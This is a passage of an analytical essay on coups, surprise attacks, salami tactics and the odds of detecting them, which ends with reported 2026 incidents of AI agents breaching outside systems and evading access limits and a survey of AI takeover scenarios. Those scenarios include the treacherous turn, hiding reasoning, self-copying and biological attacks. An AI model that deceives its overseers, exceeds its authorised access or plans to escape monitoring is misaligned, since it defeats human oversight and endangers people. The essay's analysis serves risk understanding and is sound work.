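Coups provide the largest set of real single strokes. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat the chief executive, and count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They began with 14 earlier lists, checked the events against news reports, and found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

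The share has hardly moved since. VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) gives Powell and Thyne's totals up to 3 October 2023 as 492 attempts and 245 successes. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a version from October 2024, has 491 attempts and 245 successes. The counts can still change. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger before its outcome was clear, and announced "substantial revisions" for the following weeks.

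Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s. In Africa, the region with the most attempts, the success rate fell after the 1980s and has since risen.

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960s | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970s | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980s | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990s | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000s | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010s | 17 | 8 | 47% |
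| 2020 to October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

The rise at the end rests on few cases and could be chance, since a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 14 about a fifth of the time. The rise may also reflect plotters choosing their moments more carefully. Jonathan Powell told VOA that other countries have tolerated coups less since the Cold War, so plotters tend to wait until conditions at home are terrible or until they think they can survive the foreign response.

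A success rate near one half does not show that the outcome of a coup depends on details. If a coup required eight steps to succeed, each with a 90 per cent chance, it would succeed at roughly this rate. But the rate would also be near one half if half of all attempts were certain to succeed and the rest were certain to fail, in which case details would not matter. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence of what happens during a coup.

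### Making success look settled

In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. According to War on the Rocks, he rejects the two usual accounts, in which a coup is either a battle that the stronger side wins or a violent election that the more popular side wins.

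A colonel whose regiment has not joined either side will keep his command if he backs the winner and may be shot if he backs the loser. He will therefore join the coup if he thinks it more likely than not to succeed, even if he dislikes its leaders. The other colonels are making the same calculation about him. If they all put the coup's chances at 45 per cent, they stay loyal and it fails, but if a broadcast raises that estimate to 55 per cent, they all join and it succeeds, even if nobody fires a shot and the two armies are exactly as strong as before.

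Plotters therefore try to convince officers that the matter is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact", as Australian Outlook explains. It helps if the message is public. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* connects his argument with common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A colonel who hears in a broadcast that the capital has fallen also knows that the other colonels have heard, which he couldn't learn from a private letter.

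On this account, a coup's outcome depends heavily on a few details and much less on the rest. A lost truck or a late company may change nothing if officers still think the coup is winning, whereas a rival's radio broadcast can turn the whole army. Luttwak advised seizing communications for a similar reason, although he was more concerned with stopping orders than with shaping expectations.

Seizing the television station isn't always enough for a coup to succeed. In early December 2025, soldiers in Benin took the national station and a military camp, and captured the country's two most senior army officers. Such moves usually make a coup look settled, but Nigeria then sent fighter jets and the regional bloc ECOWAS sent troops, and within hours the plotters looked certain to lose. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, any officers still waiting to see who would win concluded that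 it would be the loyalists.

Singh also finds that coup attempts by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A chief of staff can call the other generals to a meeting and present the takeover as done. A captain may have to fight his way into a radio station first, so much of what looks like luck in his coup comes from his lack of resources.

### Moscow, August 1991

Few plotters have started with more power than the eight Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. On 18 August, they cut the telephones at Gorbachev's holiday residence in Crimea. The next morning, state radio announced that he was unwell and that the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over, and tanks drove into Moscow.

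Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was at his country house. A KGB special unit had taken up positions nearby, but the plotters never ordered it to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament, climbed onto a tank in front of the cameras and called the takeover illegal. The evening news on state television showed part of the scene. Viewers also saw Yanayev's hands tremble at a press conference.

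By then, an officer ordered to storm the parliament had good reason to doubt that the plotters would be in charge a week later. Commanders stalled, and some told Yeltsin's side they would not attack. The assault planned for the night of 20 August did not take place, though three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and Gorbachev returned to Moscow early the next day. Because the plotters kept him out of power for only three days, Powell and Thyne count the attempt as a failure.

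The coup plotters did not order Yeltsin's arrest because they were hesitant. They wanted the takeover to look legal, some of them hoped he would come to terms, and few wanted to be responsible for bloodshed. The same hesitation led them to leave the parliament's telephone lines open and not to attack the building. Arresting Yeltsin that morning would have removed the rival around whom everyone else gathered, but hesitation might still have spoiled a later step. Although the plotters had more tanks than they needed, they had no backup way to make officers believe in them.

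### Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian airfields

Two surprise air attacks show that a single stroke can succeed despite errors, or fail in its purpose even when most details go well.

On 7 December 1941, some 350 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in two waves. The defenders had two warnings. An American destroyer sank a midget submarine near the harbour entrance more than an hour before the first bombs fell. Radar operators then saw the first wave approaching, but the officer on duty took it for a flight of American bombers due from California. The Japanese were lucky that nobody acted on either warning in time.

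The aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour, and Japan lost 29 planes. But the Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the attackers left the fuel tanks, the repair yards and the submarine base almost untouched. Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers, decided against another strike. The defenders were now alert, and he didn't know where the American carriers were. The US Navy repaired six of the battleships and returned them to service, while submarines from the undamaged base attacked Japanese shipping. Admiral Nimitz later thought the loss of the fuel alone would have prolonged the war by two years.

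The carriers' absence was bad luck for Japan and had large effects in 1942, but it is much harder to argue that it changed who won. The United States commissioned 17 large carriers of the new Essex class before the war ended. If Nagumo had sunk three carriers and burned the fuel, Japan would have had longer to fortify its islands, but it would still have needed the Americans to give up. When a strike falls this far short of the threshold, its details affect the length of the war more than the outcome.

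Israel's attack on Egypt's air force on 5 June 1967 had a goal that one morning of bombing could achieve. Israel had about 200 combat aircraft to Egypt's more than 400, and it kept only 12 fighters back to defend its own territory. The rest flew low, with their radios silent, and arrived after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed and while many of its commanders were still on their way to work.

The pilots bombed the runways first, so that aircraft they missed could not take off, and then came back to fire on the parked planes. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, and some pilots flew four missions that day. The first wave destroyed nearly 200 Egyptian aircraft and the second about 100 more. Later that day, Israel attacked the air forces of Jordan and Syria. It lost 19 aircraft.

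Repeated waves made individual failures unimportant. If each wave destroys 60 per cent of what the previous ones left, three waves destroy about 94 per cent, and if a squadron gets lost in the first wave, another can replace it an hour later. Unlike a nuclear attacker, Israel also didn't need to destroy everything, because a few dozen surviving Egyptian fighters could not control the sky over Sinai.

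The opening still depended on surprise, which luck helped preserve. A Jordanian radar station saw the Israeli planes and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had changed their codes the day before and could not read it. With a few minutes' notice, they could have put many of their fighters in the air, and later waves would have faced a different battle. Suppose a plan has seven steps with good backups, each working 99 per cent of the time, and one step that nobody can repeat, which has a 60 per cent chance of working. The whole plan works about 56 per cent of the time, and perfecting the seven steps with backups would raise that only to 60 per cent.

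### The bomb of 20 July 1944

Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's attempt to kill Adolf Hitler is probably the best-known example of a plan that failed because of a detail. Stauffenberg brought two explosive charges to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He had lost his right hand and two fingers of his left in the war, so arming the charges was slow, and a sergeant interrupted him. He put only one charge in his briefcase, placed it near Hitler under the conference table and left. Another officer seems to have moved the briefcase to the far side of a thick table support. The explosion killed four people but only injured Hitler. Historians generally think both charges together would have killed everyone in the room.

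The rest of the plan had weaknesses unrelated to the table leg. The plotters meant to use the army's emergency plan, Operation Valkyrie, to take control of Berlin, but they needed Stauffenberg both to plant the bomb and to lead the coup in Berlin, 500 kilometres away. His colleagues there received an unclear report about the explosion and did little during the roughly three hours before he arrived.

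They also failed to cut the regime's communications. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government district on the plotters' orders, went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, and Remer changed sides once he heard Hitler's voice. Other officers did the same after the radio reported that Hitler was alive. General Friedrich Fromm, who had known of the conspiracy and waited to see whether it would succeed, had Stauffenberg shot that night.

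If Hitler had died, the plotters would still have had to deal with the SS, the Nazi leadership and many loyal officers. If their chance of doing so was one in three, even a bomb that was certain to kill Hitler would have given the coup only a one-in-three chance of success. The detail is therefore a much better explanation for Hitler's survival than for the coup's failure.

Earlier attempts on Hitler also failed because of details, though different ones. In November 1939, a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall, and it exploded 13 minutes after Hitler had left. In March 1943, army officers put a bomb on his aircraft, and it didn't go off. This is roughly what one should expect from plans with several uncertain steps. If a plan has eight steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, it will fail 57 per cent of the time, and after every failure a historian can point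 to a step that ought to have worked. Successful plans have near misses too, such as the unread Jordanian warning, but people have less reason to look for them.

### Plots that leave no record

History mainly records the single strokes that somebody decided to attempt. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters will not act without some assurance of success, because they risk prison, exile or death. It counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one for every 25 years of a country's existence. Many more people must have considered a coup and decided against it.

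If only the more promising plots go ahead, the recorded success rate can be much higher than the odds of a typical plot. Suppose that out of 1,000 plots, 100 have a 50 per cent chance of success and 900 have a 5 per cent chance. If only the better 100 go ahead, about half of the recorded attempts will succeed. If all 1,000 went ahead, fewer than 10 per cent would succeed.

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes some of them. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Successes make up 54 per cent of attempts, but 41 per cent of events when conspiracies are included, and the list still omits every plot that stayed secret. Failed attempts are also harder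 to find in old newspapers than changes of government, which probably raises the recorded success rate a little further.

Plotters who expect to be arrested, however, may strike before they are ready. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters reportedly brought their coup forward by several hours after the intelligence service became suspicious, so tanks appeared on the streets while most people were still awake. A failed attempt like this lowers the success rate, even though the original plan may have been sound.

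Comparisons within the record are somewhat more reliable than the overall rate. Senior and junior officers both choose when to act, yet senior officers succeed more often, which is hard to explain if coups depend mainly on accidents. The Israeli attack suggests that repeated attempts and a generous margin can make most accidents harmless, though a single success chosen with hindsight can't show how much they help. There is less evidence that planning can make accidents harmless in a step that allows only one attempt, such as achieving surprise or killing a particular man.

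## Which is easier to see coming and to stop?

A surprise attack succeeds only if nobody acts in time on the signs that it is coming, and a long campaign of small actions leaves many more signs. Exposure is the chance, per action or per period, that someone notices or interrupts a hostile effort. If exposure is 1 per cent per action, an opponent will notice or interrupt at least one of eight actions about 8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^8), and at least one of 400 actions about 98 per cent of the time. To keep the risk at 8 per cent over 400 actions, the attacker would have to cut exposure to about one in 5,000 per action.

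This comparison understates the single stroke's risk of detection, because large steps are usually easier to notice than small ones. A plotter who sounds out a garrison commander takes a bigger risk than an intruder who tries one more password. If each of a coup's eight steps has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the overall chance of exposure is 57 per cent. A campaign of 400 actions carries the same overall risk if the chance for each action is about 0.2 per cent, nearly 50 times lower than for each step of the coup.

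A stroke such as a coup may take only one night, but the plotters also risk discovery from the time they bring in their first recruit. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 0.5 per cent chance per week of giving it away. Twenty people who plan for ten weeks will be found out about 63 per cent of the time, and five people who plan for two weeks about 5 per cent of the time.

### Noticing an action and stopping a campaign

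An opponent that notices a hostile action must still understand it, decide to respond and have the means to do so. Japan knew that American submarines were sinking its ships, and British codebreakers could often locate U-boats before the Allies had enough escorts and aircraft to make full use of this information. The table holds exposure at 1 per cent and varies how often a noticed action leads to a response that ends the whole effort.

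| How often noticing an action ends the effort | Chance of being stopped, eight actions | Chance of being stopped, 400 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 8% | 98% |
| Half the time | 4% | 87% |
| One time in 20 | 0.4% | 18% |
| One time in 100 | 0.1% | 4% |

In the last two rows, the opponent almost certainly notices the long campaign but usually fails to stop it. A long campaign therefore works mainly when its actions are legal, deniable, tolerated or too small to justify a response. If a single discovery would end the campaign, one with 400 actions has almost no chance of succeeding unless each action is extremely well hidden.

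The defender has more time to respond to a long campaign. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, the first discovery comes after about 100 actions on average, which leaves 300 to come in a campaign of 400. A government that discovers a coup at the plot's seventh step may have an hour to respond.

Defenders can also watch the running total rather than individual actions. An investor could gain control of a company through thousands of ordinary share purchases, none of which would alarm anyone. US law requires most investors who acquire more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stake, so the company usually learns of the build-up while it can still react. This works because shares can be counted, but few governments have an equally good measure of a rival's influence or of how many officials it has recruited.

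### Slices too thin to fight over

A series of small hostile actions that each go unanswered is often called salami tactics. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to cut off ever larger parts of their own party like slices of salami. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, defines the method as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, in which one side takes something and leaves the other to choose between accepting the loss and fighting to reverse it. Maass finds the method most attractive when, among other conditions, retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and the expansionist can calm fears about what it will take next.

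In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling thought a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts wading, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each step was only slightly different from what they had just allowed.

Schelling's explanation is that most commitments are vague in detail. A state may promise to defend a border, but it won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers wandering across it. A rival can test how much the state will tolerate by sending a patrol or stopping a convoy. If the rival meets resistance, it calls the incident a mistake; otherwise it continues on a larger scale, and the earlier incident becomes a precedent.

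Slow pressure can also leave the victim to make the dangerous decision. In 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French depended on those supplies and gave in. Expelling them by force would have meant fighting an ally, whereas withholding supplies did little harm on the first day and gave the French no attacking troops to fire on.

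Schelling also wrote that salami tactics "do not always work". He thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. A state that can't define every violation in advance may gain from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. If it responds forcefully to one small violation in 30, chosen at random, a rival that plans 60 of them has about a 13 per cent chance of facing no response. The defender can then tolerate most violations without making the whole campaign safe for the rival, provided its occasional response hurts the rival more than the violations helped it.

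### Land taken without a war

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state simply seized territory (a fait accompli), far more than those in which a state got land by threatening its owner. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, including failures. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war.

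Such a seizure does not have to be hidden once it has happened. It succeeds because the victim would have to start or widen a war to get back a reef or a few villages. But the seizure is often sudden, so it resembles a small single stroke as much as a step in a cumulative strategy. Altman's figures support the claim that limiting the size of a gain can make it easier to keep. They do not show how often a series of such gains grew into a large conquest, as a cumulative strategy would require.

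Altman also finds that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. Argentina's leaders seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, believing that Britain would not fight for them. Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered in June. An attacker who has taken several slices without trouble may have learned little about how the victim will respond to the next one, because the victim's patience can run out without warning.

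### Speed, intensity and control

Discovery matters much more in subversion than in open warfare. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules, such as a government ministry or a computer network, to turn the system against its owner. An army can keep fighting after the enemy has seen it, but a victim who discovers a spy can arrest him, and one who discovers an intruder's software can delete it and repair the flaw that let it in.

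Maschmeyer argues that subversion involves a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the target system and the effects of manipulating it. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. Larger effects usually require access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk of discovery. More careful preparation can reduce that risk, but it takes time.

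Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread far beyond the plant at Natanz, apparently by accident. An antivirus firm in Belarus found it in June 2010. As in the exposure calculation, each additional infected computer gives another owner a chance to notice the software. One discovery can also protect many other victims, because they can all install the same fix.

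The trade-off is bad for anyone hoping to make a large, fast and well-controlled attack in secret. It allows small operations to be quick and precise, but Maschmeyer thinks these are very unlikely to have strategically significant effects. His view conflicts with cyber persistence theory, which holds that many small gains can shift the balance between states. However, he studies operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems, not those that only collect information. An intruder who copies designs for five years never has to reveal himself by breaking anything, so his thefts could add up even if Maschmeyer is right about sabotage.

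Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that it fitted them. Healey (2022) objected in Lawfare that Maschmeyer's pessimism about cyber operations ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use such operations in many settings, but that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. The trade-off applies only when everything else stays the same. An attacker with ten times as many skilled people might improve its speed, intensity and control together, so the theory is more useful for understanding the choices open to a given attacker than the most any attacker could do.

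### Signals and noise

The signs of a single stroke can be plentiful and still hard to read. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) found that several American agencies each held part of the evidence before the Japanese attack, but secrecy rules and ordinary bureaucratic delay kept the parts separate, and nobody at the centre put them together. Officials also received a great deal of what she called noise, signals that pointed to something else, such as a Japanese move into Siberia or southward. The southern signals were correct, but they drew attention away from Hawaii.

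Warning signs are much weaker when scattered across agencies than when combined. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 500, and a certain sign, such as a change of radio codes, appears in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. An official who sees the sign should put the chance of attack at only about 3.5 per cent, because ordinary weeks are far more common. Adding a separate, equally reliable sign from another agency raises the chance to 39 per cent, and a third raises it to 92 per cent. Three agencies with one sign each may therefore all reasonably conclude that an attack is unlikely.

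In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling described the attack's results as sudden and concentrated but the failure behind them as "cumulative" and widespread. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) also quotes his remark that people are unable "to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. In the example above, a government that waits until it is 90 per cent sure will do nothing until the third sign, which may be the aircraft themselves.

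Acting on the first sign would also produce about 28 false alarms for every real attack. That might still be worthwhile if an alert causes little disruption and being caught unprepared would be catastrophic.

### Warnings that did not lead to a response

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) puts more of the blame on leaders than on analysts. He argues that leaders often dismiss correct warnings, and that no reorganisation of the intelligence services can prevent this. He repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the researcher told worried colleagues that they were wrong to predict war, and he said he had been mistaken only twice.

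False alarms also weaken later warnings. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues for taking the danger seriously. He could no longer persuade them in October, when he was right.

Some leaders hold back because they fear that preparing will provoke the attack. According to *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative. Germany had made its decision months earlier, but the gamble would have been defensible if it had still been undecided.

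INSS (2024), a paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, goes further and describes an unbroken string of successful strategic surprises at the start of twentieth-century wars. It argues that groupthink or closed minds are unlikely to explain this, because all the defenders were surprised even though some must have been less prone to these failings than others. Like the record of coups, this record leaves out attempts that never took place. A government that thinks it has lost surprise can call off its attack, and the analysts who warned of it then appear to have been wrong. The finding therefore shows that attackers who go ahead usually achieve surprise, but it doesn't show that defenders never detect an attack in time.

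Surprise also comes in degrees. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) criticises the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel had a few hours' notice from a well-placed agent that Egypt and Syria would attack, and it began calling up its reserves. The attack came at about two in the afternoon. The warning came too late for Israel to hold the Suez Canal, but it brought forward the mobilisation that Israel's counterattacks depended on.

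Single strokes tend to be harder to see in time than cumulative campaigns, but easier to respond to. Once a stroke has begun, the defender seldom doubts that a response is needed, as the American reaction to Pearl Harbor showed. A campaign of small actions may never make the need that clear, and the defender's leaders may watch it for years and still disagree about whether it matters.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

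In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) doing things nobody had authorised. These cases are the closest thing to real evidence on how quickly people notice and stop such behaviour.

In the largest attack, from 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

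The exposure calculation assumes that each message has an independent chance of alerting someone. If that chance were even one in 10,000, all 70,000 messages would go unnoticed only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if nobody is watching the channel, the chances are not independent, and 70,000 messages may be no more visible than one. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to stop the agents before they had attacked another company.

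On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic in September.

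Both companies slowed their work. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests that reached outside systems, and it paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for several weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of this training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

These measures did not prevent another case. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved a model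 planned for release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

None of these cases was shown to be a bid for lasting power. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Once the developers understood what had happened, they could stop the agents, because the models ran on computers the developers controlled. The cases are better evidence that capable agents can cross boundaries unnoticed for a time than that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

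Nobody can count the incidents that went undetected. Five known cases could mean ten in total if monitors catch half of them, or 100 if they catch one in 20. Two independent reviews of the same records would help somewhat in estimating the total. If one found ten incidents, the other found eight, and four were on both lists, the usual estimate would be 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 incidents. But that estimate assumes each review had a fair chance of finding every incident, and both would miss any actions that an agent had kept out of the records.

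## Which kind of strategy AI takeover scenarios assume

Even after the incidents of 2026, nobody has documented an AI system that tried to take power from people, so most thinking about how one might relies on scenarios written by researchers. It helps to ask of each scenario whether anyone plans the outcome, whether the steps depend on one another, whether there is a final stroke, and what exactly has to go right. Some scenarios best known for a sudden takeover begin with a build-up, and in some of the gradual ones nobody is trying to take over.

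### Sudden takeovers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known sudden takeover scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents at first, then become safer as they get smarter. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. A research team then builds an AI capable of general reasoning and tests it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. The AI behaves better as its intelligence grows, so the team lets it out.

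In the scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Sandbox tests could not reveal this in advance, because an AI waiting for its chance would behave as well as one that shared its developers' goals.

Bostrom's scenario is a single stroke in the sense that one change of behaviour decides the outcome. But he also writes that the AI may "play nice and build strength while weak", which is accumulation. *Superintelligence* divides the takeover into phases, each dependent on the one before. The AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any person, prepares in secret so that its programmers don't shut it down, and acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide. The takeover resembles a coup if the secret preparation takes a weekend, but if it takes 20 years, the takeover belongs with the scenarios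 in which an AI accumulates first and strikes later.

Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea of a treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might let its developers shut it down if it expected them to give its successor similar goals. It could even malfunction in a way that taught them a false lesson and led them to trust the next system more. The successor would then carry out the takeover that the first AI had prepared. An AI might also turn on people without having planned to or having faked its earlier good behaviour. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

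The AI waits to strike until it has a decisive strategic advantage, so few things have to go right during the strike. It is in more danger earlier, when programmers could still shut it down if they discovered its intentions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They compare humanity to an amateur playing a top chess program, where a spectator can be sure who will win without being able to predict the moves. They also argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at safety, because methods tested on AIs too weak to take over have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

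The takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story is less sudden than the one in this argument. An AI called Sable hides its reasoning from its developers, copies itself onto other computers, earns money and recruits people online. It then releases a virus that gives many people cancer. The survivors give AI systems more computing power in the hope of finding treatments, and Sable uses it to become far more capable and eventually displace humanity. Sable therefore gains power gradually before the attack and faster after it. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route, not a forecast.

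Yudkowsky's earlier online essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives an example much closer to a single stroke. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. If the AI had no other route, one careful company could stop it. The chess comparison implies that it would have other routes, so the details of any one would matter much less.

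### Building up before the blow

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional chronicle by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, the AI spends much longer building up. The chronicle has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and its writers say they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending either one. In the story, a leading American company automates its own AI research. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that retells the story, the AI has 300,000 superhuman researchers at its disposal and begins designing a successor loyal to it and not to humans. The company's staff find evidence that the AI is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it, which it does in the race ending.

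The next stage is largely cumulative. The AI wants people to use it everywhere, which AI 2027 describes as easy to arrange because people already want to. The AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to make adoption go smoothly, while its opponents lose credibility. Each week without obvious treachery increases everyone's trust, and the US government becomes very unlikely to shut the AI down. The country also builds robots and factories very quickly. If one factory failed, the others would still be useful, and the gains compound because robots can build more robots.

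In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the stroke comes in mid-2030 and completes a takeover that has largely happened already. The AI has enough robots to manage without people and enough influence that the government won't stop it. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

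The attack also has backups, since there are a dozen weapons and the drones can kill any survivors. The AI had no comparable backup earlier, when it needed a loyal successor and a committee willing to continue. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects under outside oversight, and this takeover does not happen. The outcome therefore still depends on what a few people decide in one month, even though the scenario includes years of accumulation.

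The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a much slower takeover in a 2025 paper, *Strategic Patience*, and in an article for a general audience, *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. In the article, an AI works its way into telephone networks, power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, and nudges governments through the policies it recommends. It tries to rule people directly only after they have come to depend on it for essential decisions. Yampolskiy expects human resistance to be negligible by then.

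Most of this is cumulative in Wylie's sense, because a hospital that refuses the AI's services does not stop a power company from buying them. But all the placements could fail for the same reason. If someone proved in the twentieth year that the AI was hostile, every customer would have a reason to remove it at once. The AI must therefore keep its aims unchanged and hidden for decades. Yampolskiy's scenario ends in "direct dominance", which could mean an attack or just orders that nobody can refuse, so it may not need a violent stroke.

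*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, describes a shorter scenario of this kind. An AI earns the trust of company executives by producing one research breakthrough after another. It gathers resources and influence until it is confident it can overpower humanity, and then makes its attempt. By then it may have designed new weapons, as well as the robots and chip factories it would need to rebuild its infrastructure afterwards. The paper calls the exact form of such an attempt very uncertain, but as in the other scenarios, the AI waits until it expects to win.

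### Coups with AI soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who use AI to seize a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI systems could replace them and obey one leader. The systems could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. A few people might also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade or break into other computers.

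A Forethought story set in 2030 combines all three dangers. The US government puts the country's most advanced AI development under one project, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and no outside tester can find it. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks built on these systems. When the president moves towards war with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

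The plan includes both a chain and a collection. The chain is the AI's loyalty, which has to survive every new generation. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten, although a leader who could test each generation privately might repair a failure. The drones and tanks are a collection, and Reeves doesn't need all of them. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

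Reeves's coup involves fewer uncertainties on the night than an ordinary coup. In Singh's account, the outcome of an ordinary coup depends on what each officer expects the others to do. Robots that obey Reeves don't wait to see who is winning, so he has less need for a convincing broadcast. The steps that have to go right in detail happen months or years earlier, in laboratories and procurement offices.

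Forethought also describes routes to power that need less preparation or no single stroke. Someone might hack many military systems at once, a single stroke that would be easier if the systems shared a flaw. A head of state might have the army's robots openly designed to put the leader's orders above the law. AI could also help with democratic backsliding, in which officeholders gradually weaken the courts, the press and other checks on their power, and may never need to use military robots.

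These scenarios end with people in power, so they are not AI takeovers in the usual sense, but they could turn into them. Forethought notes that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that only appeared loyal, and these systems could later seize power for themselves.

### Losing control without a seizure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by doubting that a powerful AI will take its makers by surprise and quickly win a decisive advantage. He describes two scenarios, one in each half of the essay, and in Part I no one seizes power.

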